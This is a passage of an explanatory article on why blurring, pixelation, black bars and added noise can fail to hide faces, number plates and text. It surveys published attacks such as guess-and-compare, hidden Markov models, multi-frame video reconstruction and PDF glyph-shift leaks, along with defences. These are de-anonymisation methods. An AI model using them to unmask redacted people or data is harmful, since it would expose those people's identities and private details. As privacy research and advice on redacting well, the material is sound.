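When the attacker does not know the blur, the problem looks much harder. The attacker has to recover both the original and the weights from the blurred picture, so there are more unknowns than measurements. *Blind deblurring* also points out that an originally soft photograph that nobody blurred would fit the data perfectly. To rule out that answer, deblurring software relies on a prior that photographs mostly consist of smooth areas separated by a few sharp edges. A blurred picture has many weak edges instead, so the prior favors a sharper original.

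A Gaussian privacy blur is an easy case of this problem because only σ is unknown. An attacker can try a few dozen values and see which gives the cleanest result, or measure σ directly from the blurred edge of something known to be sharp, such as the border of a number plate. The MIT lecturers similarly estimated the moving car's blur from a single streak of light in the photograph.

Keeping the blur secret helps much more when the blur is complicated and changes with every image. Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026) built a camera that blurs light before it reaches the sensor (*Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*). For each frame, the camera draws 36 random numbers that set the shape of the blur, and only authorised users receive them.

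The team tested the camera on 2,578 images of faces. Software given the right numbers rebuilt the faces with a typical error of about 10 grey levels per pixel. Four leading methods for unknown blur left errors of roughly 45 to 70 levels. Neural networks trained on 10,304 pairs of clear and blurred images from the same camera left errors of 22 to 29 levels.

Lian and colleagues also measured how well face-recognition software could tell whether two pictures showed the same person, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The software scored 0.91 on faces rebuilt with the right numbers. It scored 0.67 on faces rebuilt by the best network without those numbers, counting only the reconstructions in which it could find a face.

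The same study explains why an ordinary blur cannot offer this protection. Anyone who works out a fixed blur can recover whatever an authorised person can, so the designer cannot preserve detail for authorised people alone.

A wider blur removes more detail. Doubling σ halves the cut-off frequency and leaves roughly a quarter as many waves. In the reading tests, going from the small radius to the large one lowered accuracy after reversal by 21 to 29 percentage points, but accuracy stayed far above guessing in all three sets of images.

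Compression also makes a blur harder to reverse. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by storing the fine ripples in each small square of the picture less precisely, and the information left in a blurred picture is in those faint ripples. Shu and Wu (2016), in *Quality Adaptive Low-Rank Based JPEG Decoding with Applications*, call compression noise "highly detrimental" to deblurring. They also found that software recovers much more when it models the compression and the blur together, as the search by Mahloujifar and colleagues models the rounding. The scored tests in *Privacy Blur* include no compressed copies, so its figures may be too high for pictures taken from social media.

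Stronger JPEG compression makes a blurred image harder to reconstruct. When lcamtuf saved blurred pictures as JPEGs, the reconstructions were still usable at quality settings of 95, 85 and 75, but nearly unrecognizable at 50 and below. The filter in that test was unusually easy to reverse because it gave each original pixel extra weight.

For a true Gaussian blur, the formula suggests that moderate compression removes some detail but leaves the rest recoverable. If compression raised the error from half a grey level to five levels, the cut-off at σ = 4 would drop from 0.13 to about 0.10. In a picture 28 pixels square, about 30 of the 50 surviving numbers would remain.

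## Pixelation, and why video gives detail back

Pixelation averages neighbouring pixels, as blur does, but it keeps one average per block instead of one per pixel. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, one number replaces 256, which makes a single pixelated picture much harder to reverse than a blurred one. A video can supply many of the missing values.

### One mosaic, many originals

In the row from the scanned page, almost eleven million sequences of four grey levels have the average 120. Changes that cancel out within a block leave its average unchanged, and the number of possible pictures multiplies with each additional block. If pixel values didn't have to be whole numbers, infinitely many pictures would share each mosaic.

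The search that Mahloujifar and colleagues used against blur recovers no detail from a pixelated image. It looks for a picture that matches the published one after pixelation, and the published image already does, because averaging a block of identical values changes nothing.

Starting the search from random noise doesn't help. All the pixels in a block affect the average equally, so each step makes them all lighter or darker by the same amount. The search ends with the same noise, shifted to the right brightness, and averaging many such results only reproduces the mosaic.

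In their tests, each house-number digit became a mosaic of 4 × 4 blocks. A program trained on clear digits read 25.87% of these mosaics correctly before the attempted reversal and 25.88% after it. The score for handwritten digits went from 23.5% to 23.4%, and the score for number plates stayed at 24.6%. The same reversal method had raised every score substantially on blurred images.

An attacker therefore needs prior knowledge to choose among the candidates. Printed text is predictable enough that Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016) recovered it from pixelated images in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, even though pixelation cannot in general be reversed. Software trained on faces can also fill in a plausible face, though it may be the wrong one.

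### How much identity fits in a few averages

A pixelated picture can lose most of its detail and still hold enough information to identify the person. One of the face collections that McPherson and colleagues pixelated contains pictures 92 pixels wide and 112 high. Blocks of 16 × 16 pixels reduce each picture to 6 × 7 blocks, or 42 averages, which hold at most 336 bits at 8 bits each. Picking out one of the 40 people in the collection takes 5.3 bits, and picking out one person among everyone alive takes about 33.

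The amount that helps to identify someone is again much smaller. Suppose that lighting, pose and expression make an average vary as much between two pictures of the same person as it does between two people. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the average carries about half a bit of information on identity. Forty-two independent averages would then carry 21 bits, enough to separate about two million people. If neighbouring averages were so similar that the 42 were equivalent to only twenty independent ones, they would carry 10 bits, enough to separate about a thousand people.

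A successful attack sets a lower limit on how much information about identity the mosaics keep. McPherson and colleagues trained a network on these mosaics, and it correctly identified 96% of the faces in 80 test pictures. With 40 equally likely people, that accuracy is possible only if the mosaics carry at least about 4.9 bits about identity. The test cannot show how much more they carry, because identifying one of 40 people never requires more than 5.3 bits.

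Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that pixelation never makes it easier to tell two people apart, but it may not make it harder either. Their extreme example is an all-black picture and an all-white one, which pixelation leaves unchanged.

### Block size depends on face size

Blocks of 16 pixels reduce a small face to 6 × 7 averages, but they leave 14 × 14, almost five times as many, for a face 224 pixels square. In a group photograph pixelated with one block size, a face 300 pixels wide near the camera keeps about 19 blocks across, while a face 60 pixels wide at the back keeps four. The person in the foreground, who is often the subject of the picture, therefore gets the least protection. Taking the same photograph at twice the resolution in each direction without changing the block size also leaves four times as many averages.

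McPherson and colleagues warn that comparisons between block sizes have to take resolution into account, but they don't do this in their caption to the *Guardian* photograph of the police raid. They write that the officers' faces seem to have 12-pixel blocks, and that the network could still name 57% of celebrities with 16-pixel blocks, which hide more. The celebrities' faces were 224 pixels wide. If an officer's face was 60 pixels wide, it was only five blocks across, compared with fourteen in the experiment, and 57% would be far too high an estimate.

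The notation is also confusing because it differs between papers. McPherson and colleagues use "8 × 8" to mean blocks eight pixels wide, while *Privacy Blur* uses "4 × 4" to mean four blocks across the whole image. On a digit image 32 pixels wide, both describe the same mosaic. Networks trained on pixelated handwritten digits had similar scores in the two studies, 83.4% and 83.5%.

A publisher can avoid the problem by fixing the number of blocks per face, as Mahloujifar and colleagues do, so that the blocks grow with the face.

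### A moving subject under a fixed grid

Video-editing software often fixes the grid of blocks to the frame, so when a subject moves, each frame contains different averages of the same underlying image.

For example, a subject four pixels wide has values 10, 50, 200 and 90 on a black background (value 0). The blocks are two pixels wide, and the subject moves one pixel between the two frames.

| Frame | Pixels in each block | Published averages |
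|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 50), (200, 90) | 30, 145 |
| 2 | (0, 10), (50, 200), (90, 0) | 5, 125, 45 |

Neither frame is enough alone. Together they give the whole row:

- The first block of frame 2 holds a background pixel and the subject's first pixel, and they must add up to 2 × 5 = 10. The background is 0, so the first pixel is 10.
- The first block of frame 1 adds up to 2 × 30 = 60, so the second pixel is 60 − 10 = 50.
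- The middle block of frame 2 adds up to 250, so the third pixel is 200.
- The second block of frame 1 adds up to 290, so the fourth pixel is 90.

The last average in frame 2 confirms the answer, since 90 and 0 average 45.

The chain starts from the known background because the three averages that involve only the subject, 30, 125 and 145, would fit the row 15, 45, 205 and 85 equally well. Adding a fixed amount to every other pixel and subtracting it from the rest never changes the average of two neighbours, so averages over blocks of two cannot reveal that pattern, however often the subject moves.

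In a real picture, the blocks are square, and the subject has to shift both across and down. Blocks b pixels wide have b² different positions relative to the subject, and recovering all the detail from the averages alone takes every one of them, which means 16 positions for 4-pixel blocks and 256 for 16-pixel blocks. At 30 frames a second, 256 frames take more than eight seconds, even if no position repeats.

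### Recovering a number plate and a face

Cavedon, Foschini and Vigna (2011), in *Getting the Face Behind the Squares*, used this arithmetic in a working attack on pixelated video. Their software uses the unpixelated parts of the picture to track its movement from frame to frame, then writes one equation for every block in every frame. Pixels that the mosaic leaves uncovered in some frames provide further equations, because their values are visible.

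Solving these equations directly produced a chessboard pattern of mostly impossible pixel values, even on an artificial video in which only the picture's position changed. The cause was rounding. Isolating a pixel means taking differences between block averages and multiplying them by the number of pixels in a block. With blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, the multiplier is 100, so an error of half a grey level in one average becomes an error of 50 levels. Each calculation combines four averages, so the errors can add up to 200 levels.

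Their solution was to look for the picture x that makes this sum smallest:

‖Px − a − ε‖² + α × TV(x)

Here a is the list of published averages, and P is the table of which pixels went into which average. ε lets each average differ by up to half a level to allow for rounding. TV(x), the total variation, is the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, and α sets how much it counts. A chessboard has a very high total variation, so the search avoids it and favours pictures with smooth areas and a few sharp edges.

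This recovered a large amount of detail from the artificial video, which used 10-pixel blocks and 100 different positions. It still worked when the researchers randomly removed half the frames, because the preference for smooth areas made up for the missing equations.

They then filmed a parked car for four seconds with a hand-held consumer camcorder and pixelated its number plate in 4-pixel blocks. The person filming tried to stand still, but small hand tremors moved the camera enough to make the reconstruction possible. The plate was unreadable in the pixelated video but clearly readable in the reconstruction.

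For the last test, the researchers filmed a face for ten seconds and pixelated it in 8-pixel blocks. The software fitted a picture to all 300 frames, discarded about 50 that matched the picture much less closely than the rest, and fitted it again. This removed frames in which the subject blinked. The researchers describe the reconstructed face as clearly identifiable, but they judged this themselves with the original beside it and did not ask anyone else to identify the person.

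The attack assumes that the subject stays still relative to the background and that the camera only shifts or turns slightly, without zooming or tilting the horizon. People whose faces are hidden in news footage usually talk and turn their heads, so most interviews are harder to attack than the footage in this experiment.

### The $50 challenge

Text on a computer screen suits the method much better, because it stays exactly the same as its window moves. In March 2025, the YouTuber Jeff Geerling pixelated the contents of a folder in one of his videos and offered $50 to anyone who could read it. Three people did so in less than a day, each by a slightly different method (Geerling, 2025, *It's easier than ever to de-censor videos*).

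In the video, Geerling moved the folder's window around the screen while its contents were pixelated. One of the three, a GitHub user called KoKuToru, lined up the window across many frames and combined what each revealed. Geerling compares the mosaic to shutters over a picture, which show different parts as the picture slides beneath them. KoKuToru first selected the window by hand, and small errors in the selection left the text blotchy and not quite readable. On the second attempt, KoKuToru located the window more precisely and used more frames, which made the text fully legible.

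Geerling thinks the attack would have recovered perhaps a few letters at most if the window had stayed still. The successful attempts used a video from YouTube, which compresses all uploads, so ordinary compression does not reliably prevent recovery.

### Why movement helps against pixelation more than against blur

A camera's sensor pixelates too, since each of its pixels averages the light from a small square of the scene, so photographs taken from slightly different positions can be combined into a sharper one, a technique called super-resolution. But *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) showed that the photographs provide far less useful information as the desired enlargement grows, and that methods favoring smooth pictures then produce results that are too smooth.

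Litterio, Lizarazo-Ferro and colleagues (2025) found in *Super-Resolution with Structured Motion* that the limit depends heavily on the prior. They point out that the averages from all b² positions fit together into a single picture in which every pixel is the average of the b × b square next to it. That picture is an equal-weight blur of the original. Full movement under a fixed grid therefore turns a mosaic into a blur that destroys much less than a Gaussian blur does.

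Averaging over a 14-pixel window spreads brightness about as widely as a Gaussian blur with σ = 4. A wave that repeats every five pixels and swings by 100 grey levels still swings by about 7 levels after the averaging, but by only 0.0003 after the Gaussian blur. The equal-weight average completely erases only waves that fit a whole number of times into the window, such as those that repeat every 14 or every 7 pixels, so the prior has to fill in only those waves and others close to them in frequency.

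This is why a filter's ranking depends on whether the subject moves. Pixelation discards more than Gaussian blur in a still picture, but in a long video of a rigid moving object, a Gaussian blur of similar width can hide fine detail better. Geerling suspected that blur might do better, and the arithmetic supports this for that video.

In a simulation, Litterio and colleagues combined 64 shifted pictures, each with pixels eight times too coarse, and recovered the original almost perfectly. They then used a motorised stage to move a real camera through an 8 × 8 grid of positions, three metres from a motionless target. The result showed stripes on a toy figure's overalls that were three to four times narrower than one original pixel, so the gain was about half that in the simulation. Sensor noise affects a camera but not a pixelation filter, which does exact arithmetic on stored values before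 rounding them. But the camera's movements were planned to a fraction of a pixel, while someone attacking a video has to estimate the movements.

Litterio and colleagues also calculated that averaging over windows of two different sizes, such as 4 and 7 pixels, would remove almost all of the remaining uncertainty, because each size erases different waves. Fu, Litterio and colleagues (2026) list ways for a camera to do this, including changing the zoom. In a pixelated video, a subject walking towards the camera would have a similar effect, because the face grows in the frame and each block covers a smaller part of it. Cavedon and colleagues' software could not handle zoom, but software that modelled it could use it as extra evidence.

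### What limits recovery from video

Larger blocks make recovery harder even when there are enough frames. Cavedon and colleagues tried eight block sizes from 2 to 15 pixels, and the mean squared error of the reconstruction rose in proportion to block size. With larger blocks, each rounded average covers more pixels. Doubling the block size also quadruples the number of positions an attacker needs.

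Video compression alters the averages after the filter has calculated them, so pixels in the same block no longer have exactly the same value. Cavedon and colleagues took the middle value in each block as the best estimate and suggested that modelling the compression would improve on this. Changes in lighting or in the camera's automatic settings cause a similar problem because the same part of the subject differs in brightness between frames. A longer video is therefore not always better.

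Faces are harder to restore because they change shape. A smile or a turn of the head moves pixels in ways that shifting the whole picture cannot describe. Shuvi, Fish and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Alignment for Face De-pixelization*, trained one neural network to warp neighbouring frames so they lined up and another to produce a sharp face from the aligned frames. They used 977 YouTube clips of people talking to the camera and kept a tenth for testing.

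With 16 blocks across the face, the reconstructions resembled the real people and had similar expressions. Their similarity to the real faces, measured with a face-recognition network, was 0.89, where 1 is identical, against 0.71 for a leading method that used only one frame. This comparison favours the new method, because the researchers had trained it partly to do well on the same network. The typical error per pixel was almost the same for both methods, at a little over 12 grey levels.

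Versions of the system that differed only in the number of frames give better evidence that the extra frames helped. The likeness score rose sharply between one frame and five, then more slowly up to fifteen, while the pictures became blurrier. The method still failed on unusual head positions and on fine details such as wrinkles. With only eight blocks across, it produced believable faces that looked less like the person.

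An editor could make the grid follow the subject exactly, so that each block always covers the same part of it and an unchanging subject gives the attacker no new averages. But tracking that slips by a pixel or two between frames would recreate the movement the attack needs, and a subject who turns or changes expression would still produce different averages. Geerling now plans to cover anything sensitive with a solid colour, which is simpler.

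## Reading pixelated and blurred text

An attacker can recover detail from pixelated video when the subject moves, but can often read pixelated printed text from a single still image. The attacker only has to find which letters would produce the published blocks, not restore the letters themselves, and each position has only a few dozen candidates.

The attacker can also reproduce text far more exactly than a face, because software draws a given letter in a given font almost identically every time, while two photographs of the same face always differ. Words left visible next to the hidden ones usually show the font, size and colour, so the attacker can type a guess to match, apply the same filter and compare the result with the published picture.

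### Guess and compare

Venkatraman described this attack in a 2007 blog post about account numbers on US cheques. According to Hill and colleagues, the method draws every string that would fit the space, pixelates each one and chooses the string whose mosaic is closest to the published one. The measure of closeness is

distance = √(sum over all blocks of (published value − guessed value)²)

In the example of the two printed characters, a stroke on the left gave block averages of 120 and 205, and a stroke on the right gave 205 and 120. If compression changes the published values slightly, to 123 and 203, their distance is 3.6 from the left-hand stroke's averages and 117 from the right-hand stroke's, so the left-hand stroke is still the closer match.

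The magazine Make (2007), reporting on the post, compared a blur filter to a one-way hash, a function that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Websites store passwords as hashes, and thieves who steal them hash long lists of likely passwords and look for matches. The same method works on a blurred six-digit number plate, because the list has only a million entries. Checking all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit card numbers at a million guesses a second would take more than 300 years.

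### One character at a time

A good hash changes completely when one character of the input changes, so the whole guess has to be right before anything matches. A mosaic is much weaker because each block depends only on the pixels beneath it. The blocks over the first digit show whether the guess for that digit is right, whatever the other digits are. An attacker can therefore work out the digits one at a time, with ten guesses for each, so a 16-digit number takes about 160 guesses. Carlo Graziani, commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog in 2007, pointed out that this reduces the trials for a 12-digit number from 10¹² to 120.

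In practice, letters rarely line up with the blocks, and neighbouring letters often share a column of blocks. The right guess for the first letter then looks partly wrong, because the second letter has changed the shared blocks. Hill and colleagues therefore tested short combinations of characters together. Their program finds the combination that best fits the first few blocks, keeps only the characters at the left-hand edge, moves one block to the right and repeats. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of exponentially.

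Unredacter, a public tool written by Dan Petro of the security company Bishop Fox, does something similar. The Hacker News covered its release in February 2022 in *This New Tool Can Retrieve Pixelated Text from Redacted Documents*. Petro explains in Bishop Fox's *Never, Ever, Ever Use Pixelation for Redacting Text* that the program extends its guess one letter at a time and follows every letter that fits reasonably well. If "p" and "q" both fit, it tries "p" first and returns to "q" if the rest of the text stops matching. When a pixelated block covers parts of two letters, the program compares it only up to the edge of the guessed letter, which reduces the error caused by the next one.

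Another security company, Jumpsec, had published a pixelated string as a challenge after finding that an earlier tool, Depix, worked poorly on real pictures because of their small variations. Unredacter solved the challenge in a few minutes, and Jumpsec confirmed the answer. Before that, Petro had to match the font and letter spacing by trial and error, and spent hours working out why the bottom row of blocks was too dark.

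### Reading the hidden letters from a statistical model

Guess-and-compare treats every string as equally likely, although "qu" is far more common in English than "uq". Hill and colleagues replaced it with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a hidden sequence from observed clues. Speech-recognition software used such models to identify spoken sounds in recordings. In redacted text, the characters are the hidden sequence and the blocks are the clues.

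The attacker produces thousands of samples of known text with the same font, size and filter as the hidden text. The software then slides a narrow window across each sample. The window's hidden state is the set of characters that fall at least partly inside it. As the window moves over the digits 1324, for example, it might cover 1 and 3, then 3, 2 and 4, then 2 and 4. The observation is the pattern of block values in the window, which the software replaces with the nearest of several hundred or several thousand typical patterns.

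By counting across the samples, the software estimates how likely each state is to come first, to follow each other state, and to produce each pattern. The probability of a complete reading is the product of these numbers:

P(S, O) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₂) × … × P(O₁ | S₁) × P(O₂ | S₂) × …

S₁, S₂ and so on are the states, O₁, O₂ and so on are the observed patterns, and P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. Given unknown text, the software looks for the sequence of states that makes the product largest. The Viterbi algorithm does this without trying every sequence, by working from left to right and keeping only the most probable route to each state. The model for account numbers had 110 states, so each step takes 110 × 110 = 12,100 comparisons, however long the number is.

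Suppose a block is exactly wide enough to average "q" and "u" together. The mosaics of "qu" and "uq" are then identical, so guess-and-compare has to pick one at random. The model's P(O | S) factors are also equal, but its factors for letter order strongly favour "qu".

### How much text the model recovered

Hill and colleagues scored each result by the number of single-character changes needed to correct it:

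score = 100% × (1 − changes needed ÷ length of the original)

A sentence that scored 80% came out as "Nobody is peracticing waler safey ard wearing preservemas". The researchers consider about 70% the lowest score at which a reader can still easily understand the text.

The first test used seven-digit account numbers in the 24-point font printed on US cheques. The researchers generated 20,000 random numbers, trained the model on 10,000, tuned it on 5,000 and tested it on the remaining 5,000. On clean mosaics, the model and guess-and-compare did equally well over a wide range of block sizes, and both got worse as the blocks approached the size of the type.

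With 14-pixel blocks, the model read JPEG-compressed images fairly well, while guess-and-compare was often wrong. Testing longer combinations of digits together did not help, because some wrong numbers matched the damaged mosaic more closely than the right one did. The distance measure caused these errors by not distinguishing compression damage from differences between digits. The model tolerates more mismatch because it works with probabilities.

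Email addresses in 24-point Arial gave similar results. To test a realistic case, the researchers took a screenshot of a message from Google Wallet and asked someone else to pixelate the sender's address. The model recovered noreply@wallet.google.com, although it was trained on addresses made of random strings. Guess-and-compare returned gibberish, perhaps because the screenshot was a compressed JPEG.

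Knowledge of language helped greatly in recovering English sentences. When the blocks were as large as the type, the model scored between 91% and 96% in four fonts and at sizes from 8 to 32 points. When the blocks were larger than the type, the accuracy of guess-and-compare fell sharply even without compression. The model could still recover readable text from 18-point type under a 24-point grid, where each block covers two or three letters.

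These scores probably overstate somewhat how well the model would read other kinds of text. The training and test sentences came from the same collection, which contains many short descriptions of people doing everyday things. The word patterns a model learns from them would help it less with a contract or a medical record, though an attacker could train a new model on similar documents.

The method also works on blurred text. The researchers pixelated the blurred picture before analysing it because slightly different blurs produce nearly the same mosaic, so one model can cover a range of blur widths. On 24-point text, the model scored above 70% up to a blur radius of 45 pixels, compared with 15 for guess-and-compare. This radius is almost certainly not the σ of the blur formula, because a σ of 45 pixels would erase every pattern that repeats more often than about every 90 pixels, including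 all the letters.

Hill and colleagues also tried the model on pixelated and blurred text that people had posted online, and recovered the text from every picture they examined. They did not publish these examples because the people who posted them had meant to hide the content, so the claim is hard to check. They also do not say how many pictures they examined.

### What makes the attacks fail

An attacker who does not know the font, or cannot reproduce the way the software drew it, gets poor matches. Petro found that the image editor GIMP and the browser Firefox drew the same text at slightly different lengths, and over a long line these differences push later letters into the wrong blocks. Handwriting and text photographed at an angle are harder still to match. But if a few fonts are plausible, the attacker can try each one.

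The same word can also produce many different mosaics, because an editor usually starts the grid wherever the user began dragging the mouse. Hill and colleagues trained models on one vertical position of the grid and tested them on others, and the scores fell quickly with each pixel of difference. But a grid of 8-pixel blocks has only 64 possible positions. Trying all of them raises the 160 guesses for a card number to about 10,000, which is still easy for a computer.

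Random strings and very large blocks can defeat the attack, because the mosaic may hold too little information. A 24-pixel block over 18-point text covers about 2.7 letters. If those letters are random and lower-case, identifying them takes about 12 bits, but the block's average holds at most 8 bits, and usually far fewer useful ones. By the usual estimates, English needs only one or two bits per letter, because most letter combinations never occur. A strong password is therefore safer than a sentence under a coarse mosaic, but both are readable under a fine one.

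Mahloujifar and colleagues recommend coarse mosaics and object that most of Hill and colleagues' results concern finer ones. In their own test, with only 4 × 4 blocks per number plate, their plate-reading program did hardly better than on a featureless plate. But the program did not guess possible plates and compare them with the image. The test does not rule out that method, because the 16 block averages can hold up to 128 bits and a plate with seven letters or digits needs only about 36, though variations in lighting and angle between photographs would make it difficult.

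### Neural networks that read damaged text

Recent work has moved from matching to neural networks that learn to restore or read damaged text. In *Forensic Text Recovery from Document Thumbnails Using Text-Aware U-Net*, Dhabuwala and Xu (2026) studied the tiny previews that Windows can keep after somebody deletes a Word document. Shrinking a page averages neighbouring pixels, much as pixelation does. They trained a network on 700 simulated previews paired with the clear pages and tested it on 300 others. The previews were illegible before restoration, but an ordinary text-reading program recovered over 81% of the characters from the restored pages.

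That figure may describe a single page instead of the whole test set. It matches, to three digits, the result for the one page that Dhabuwala and Xu work through as an example, where the text needed 400 corrections in 2,177 characters. The network was also trained on only one font. On a different font, the typical error per pixel rose from about 7 grey levels to about 50, and Dhabuwala and Xu do not report how many characters remained readable.

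Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, collected 8,398 images of blurry or tiny text from video of real scenes, like those a smart-glasses camera would record. They found that general-purpose models that take both images and text as input consistently perform poorly on such text. After further training on these images, their own model matched much larger ones overall and beat them on text no more than 20 pixels high. Unlike the older attacks, it does not need the exact font or filter. But movement and low resolution had degraded the text, so the result does not show how well such a model would read deliberately pixelated text.

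### Solid bars and better alternatives

Hill and colleagues recommend covering sensitive text with a solid bar. If the original document is available, they prefer to replace the sensitive words with a placeholder and make a new image, because a bar still shows the length of the hidden text. Petro also advises using only black bars, and warns against black text on a black background in Word, which anyone can read by selecting it.

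People who dislike the look of a bar can replace the real text with dummy text and blur that. Israel Torres, another reader of Schneier's blog, suggested this in 2007. An attacker who reverses the blur recovers only the dummy text.

Software that paints a matching background over the text seems to hide it well too. *Inverse Scene Text Removal* (Yoshimatsu, Takezaki and Uchida, 2025) tested two such programs. One trained network detected with about 98% accuracy whether a picture had gone through one of these programs, and another located the erased areas fairly well. But a leading text-reading network, trained on more than 12,000 erased areas, correctly read only about 2% of the words in new pictures. It eventually read over 90% correctly in its training pictures, so it had memorised those examples without learning a general way to recover erased words.

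### What a bar can still reveal

Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, examined 11 popular PDF redaction tools and found that two drew a black box but left the text underneath, where anyone could copy it. They found 6,541 names under such boxes in an archive of US court documents.

Removing text completely still leaves a gap whose width can be measured. In most fonts, letters have different widths, so only some words fit the gap. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide, but "cat" is narrower. At a cryptography conference in 2004, Naccache and Whelan showed how to use the width to recover hidden words from a short list of candidates.

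A PDF can reveal more than the width of a redacted word. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it shifts some letters slightly to correct small differences between its own layout and the font's letter widths. The size of each shift depends on the letters before it, so if somebody redacts a word, the letters to its right may keep shifts that depend on the missing word.

Bland and colleagues measured the leak by simulating redactions of American surnames in 10-point type. Identifying a surname takes 13.1 bits of information on average, weighted by how common each name is.

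| Font and source of the PDF | Bits revealed | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, width only | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, width only | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

Every letter in Courier has the same width, so the gap shows only the number of letters, which reveals 2.7 bits. Digits usually have equal widths in other fonts too, so a bar protects an account number better than a name. Under a mosaic, however, account numbers are among the easiest text to recover.

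Real documents were harder to attack. Of 769 vulnerable names in two collections of US government documents, only three matched exactly one entry in a list of about seven million names and variants. For half of the names in the larger collection, at most 494 entries remained. That could be enough for someone who has already narrowed the name to twelve people, but it would not identify a stranger.

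A bar in an ordinary picture reveals less than one in a PDF, because its width is known only to the nearest pixel or so. Bland and colleagues estimated that 235,560 names fell into about 250 distinguishable widths at 300 dots per inch, which leaves over 900 names for each width on average. They consider this a minimum estimate of the leak, because the shading of the pixels could reveal more. Rounding the width of every bar up to a fixed size, or covering the whole line, makes guessing much harder.

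Readers can also guess a hidden word from the rest of the sentence if the context makes it obvious, even when a bar covers it. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) describes using a language model to fill the gap with words that fit the context, and judging the redaction by how many different, plausible completions the model finds.

Compression can leave a fainter trace. JPEG compresses a picture in squares of 8 × 8 pixels, and every pixel slightly affects the others in its square. If a bar drawn on an already compressed picture covers only part of a square, the uncovered pixels in that square still contain small errors that depend on the covered ones. *Residual Information of Redacted Images Hidden in the Compression Artifacts* (Ho and Chang, 2008) showed that these errors can reveal whether a box had covered "YES" or "NO".

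They also photographed postal boxes with a mobile phone and covered two of the labels. An attacker who knew that each label was one of five candidates could correctly identify one label. For the other, two candidates fitted almost equally well, and the wrong one fitted slightly better.

This attack needs a very short list of candidates and a second save at higher quality than the first. The test with "YES" and "NO" used a quality setting of 50 for the first save, and the attacker did no better than guessing when the second setting was below 65. Extending the bar to cover every 8 × 8 square it touches removes all the traces.

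## Additive Gaussian noise and how it is filtered out

Additive noise changes each pixel separately by adding a random number n to its original value x, so the published value is y = x + n. Adding noise to the same photograph twice therefore gives two different results. Pixelation and Gaussian blur instead hide detail by mixing pixels together, and they produce the same output from the same picture every time.

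Because the noise is random, the exact matching that works on pixelated text fails here. An attacker who types the right word and adds noise to it gets a different pattern of specks from the published one. But noise is as likely to raise a pixel's value as to lower it, so it mostly cancels out when many pixels are averaged, while the underlying image does not. Every attack in this section relies on this difference.

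### Noise in recent privacy tools

Videos from dashboard cameras, drones and police body cameras show buildings and road layouts that software can match to photographs with known locations. In *PPEDCRF*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) add noise to the background of each frame to prevent this matching. They set the strength of the noise with a formula from differential privacy, but do not claim a formal guarantee for the video.

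*HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026) describes software that replaces a face with an artificial one, then adds a little noise and cleans up the result. The noise is meant to destroy faint traces of the original that can remain after the replacement, which an attacker's network could learn to turn back into the real face. Rosberg and colleagues report that this reduced the success of reconstruction attacks by 85.7% on average compared with rival methods.

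Other projects add noise before data leaves the owner's device. *SpinML* (2025) added it at σ = 5, 10 and 50 to reference pictures of huskies that a user sends to customise an image generator. More noise reduced leakage but made the model less useful, and even a noisy picture leaked more than a text description alone. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) added noise to the intermediate results that a hospital and a server exchange while jointly training a network on medical images, and stronger noise generally made the network less accurate. *A Distributed Framework for Privacy-Enhanced Vision Transformers on the Edge* (2025) rejects the approach for whole pictures, on the grounds that image-recovery software can reconstruct them after blurring or perturbation. It proposes cutting each picture into windows and sending these to different companies.

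### Telling two faces apart through the noise

Suppose a published picture of 92 × 112 pixels shows one of two equally likely faces, A or B, under noise with σ = 100. The attacker has clean copies of both. The faces differ by 20 grey levels root-mean-square, which means that the average squared difference per pixel is 20². Over all 10,304 pixels, the total distance between them, by the same measure that compares mosaics of text, is

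20 × √10,304 ≈ 2,030

The best possible test picks whichever face is closer to the noisy picture. This amounts to calculating one weighted sum:

score = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × yᵢ

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of pixel i in the two clean faces. The score gives more weight to pixels where the faces differ more, and none to pixels where they are identical. On average, the score is higher by Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² = 2,030², or about 4.1 million, if the picture shows A than if it shows B. The noise gives the score a standard deviation of 100 × 2,030, or 203,000, so the gap is about 20 standard deviations. An attacker who sets the threshold halfway between the two averages is wrong only when the noise moves the score more than ten standard deviations toward the other face, which happens about twice in 10²⁴ attempts.

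For any σ, the best test has an error rate of Φ(−distance ÷ 2σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Noise σ, in grey levels | Error rate of the best test | Frames needed to average the noise down to σ = 20 | Length of video at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 in 10²⁴ | 25 | 0.8 seconds |
| 300 | 0.04% | 225 | 7.5 seconds |
| 500 | 2% | 625 | 21 seconds |
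| 1,000 | 16% | 2,500 | 83 seconds |
| 1,900 | 30% | 9,025 | 5 minutes |

Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the attacker still has a real advantage even at σ = 1,900, which is more than seven times the range from black to white. At σ = 100, the chance of a mistake is below one in ten trillion even with eight billion candidates, each at least this different from the right one.

The calculation favours the attacker by assuming that the noisy values are stored in full, whereas real software clips them to the range 0 to 255. At σ = 1,900, clipping would turn about 95% of the pixels pure black or pure white. Lighter areas would still have slightly more white pixels, so the best test's error would rise only from 30% to about 33%.

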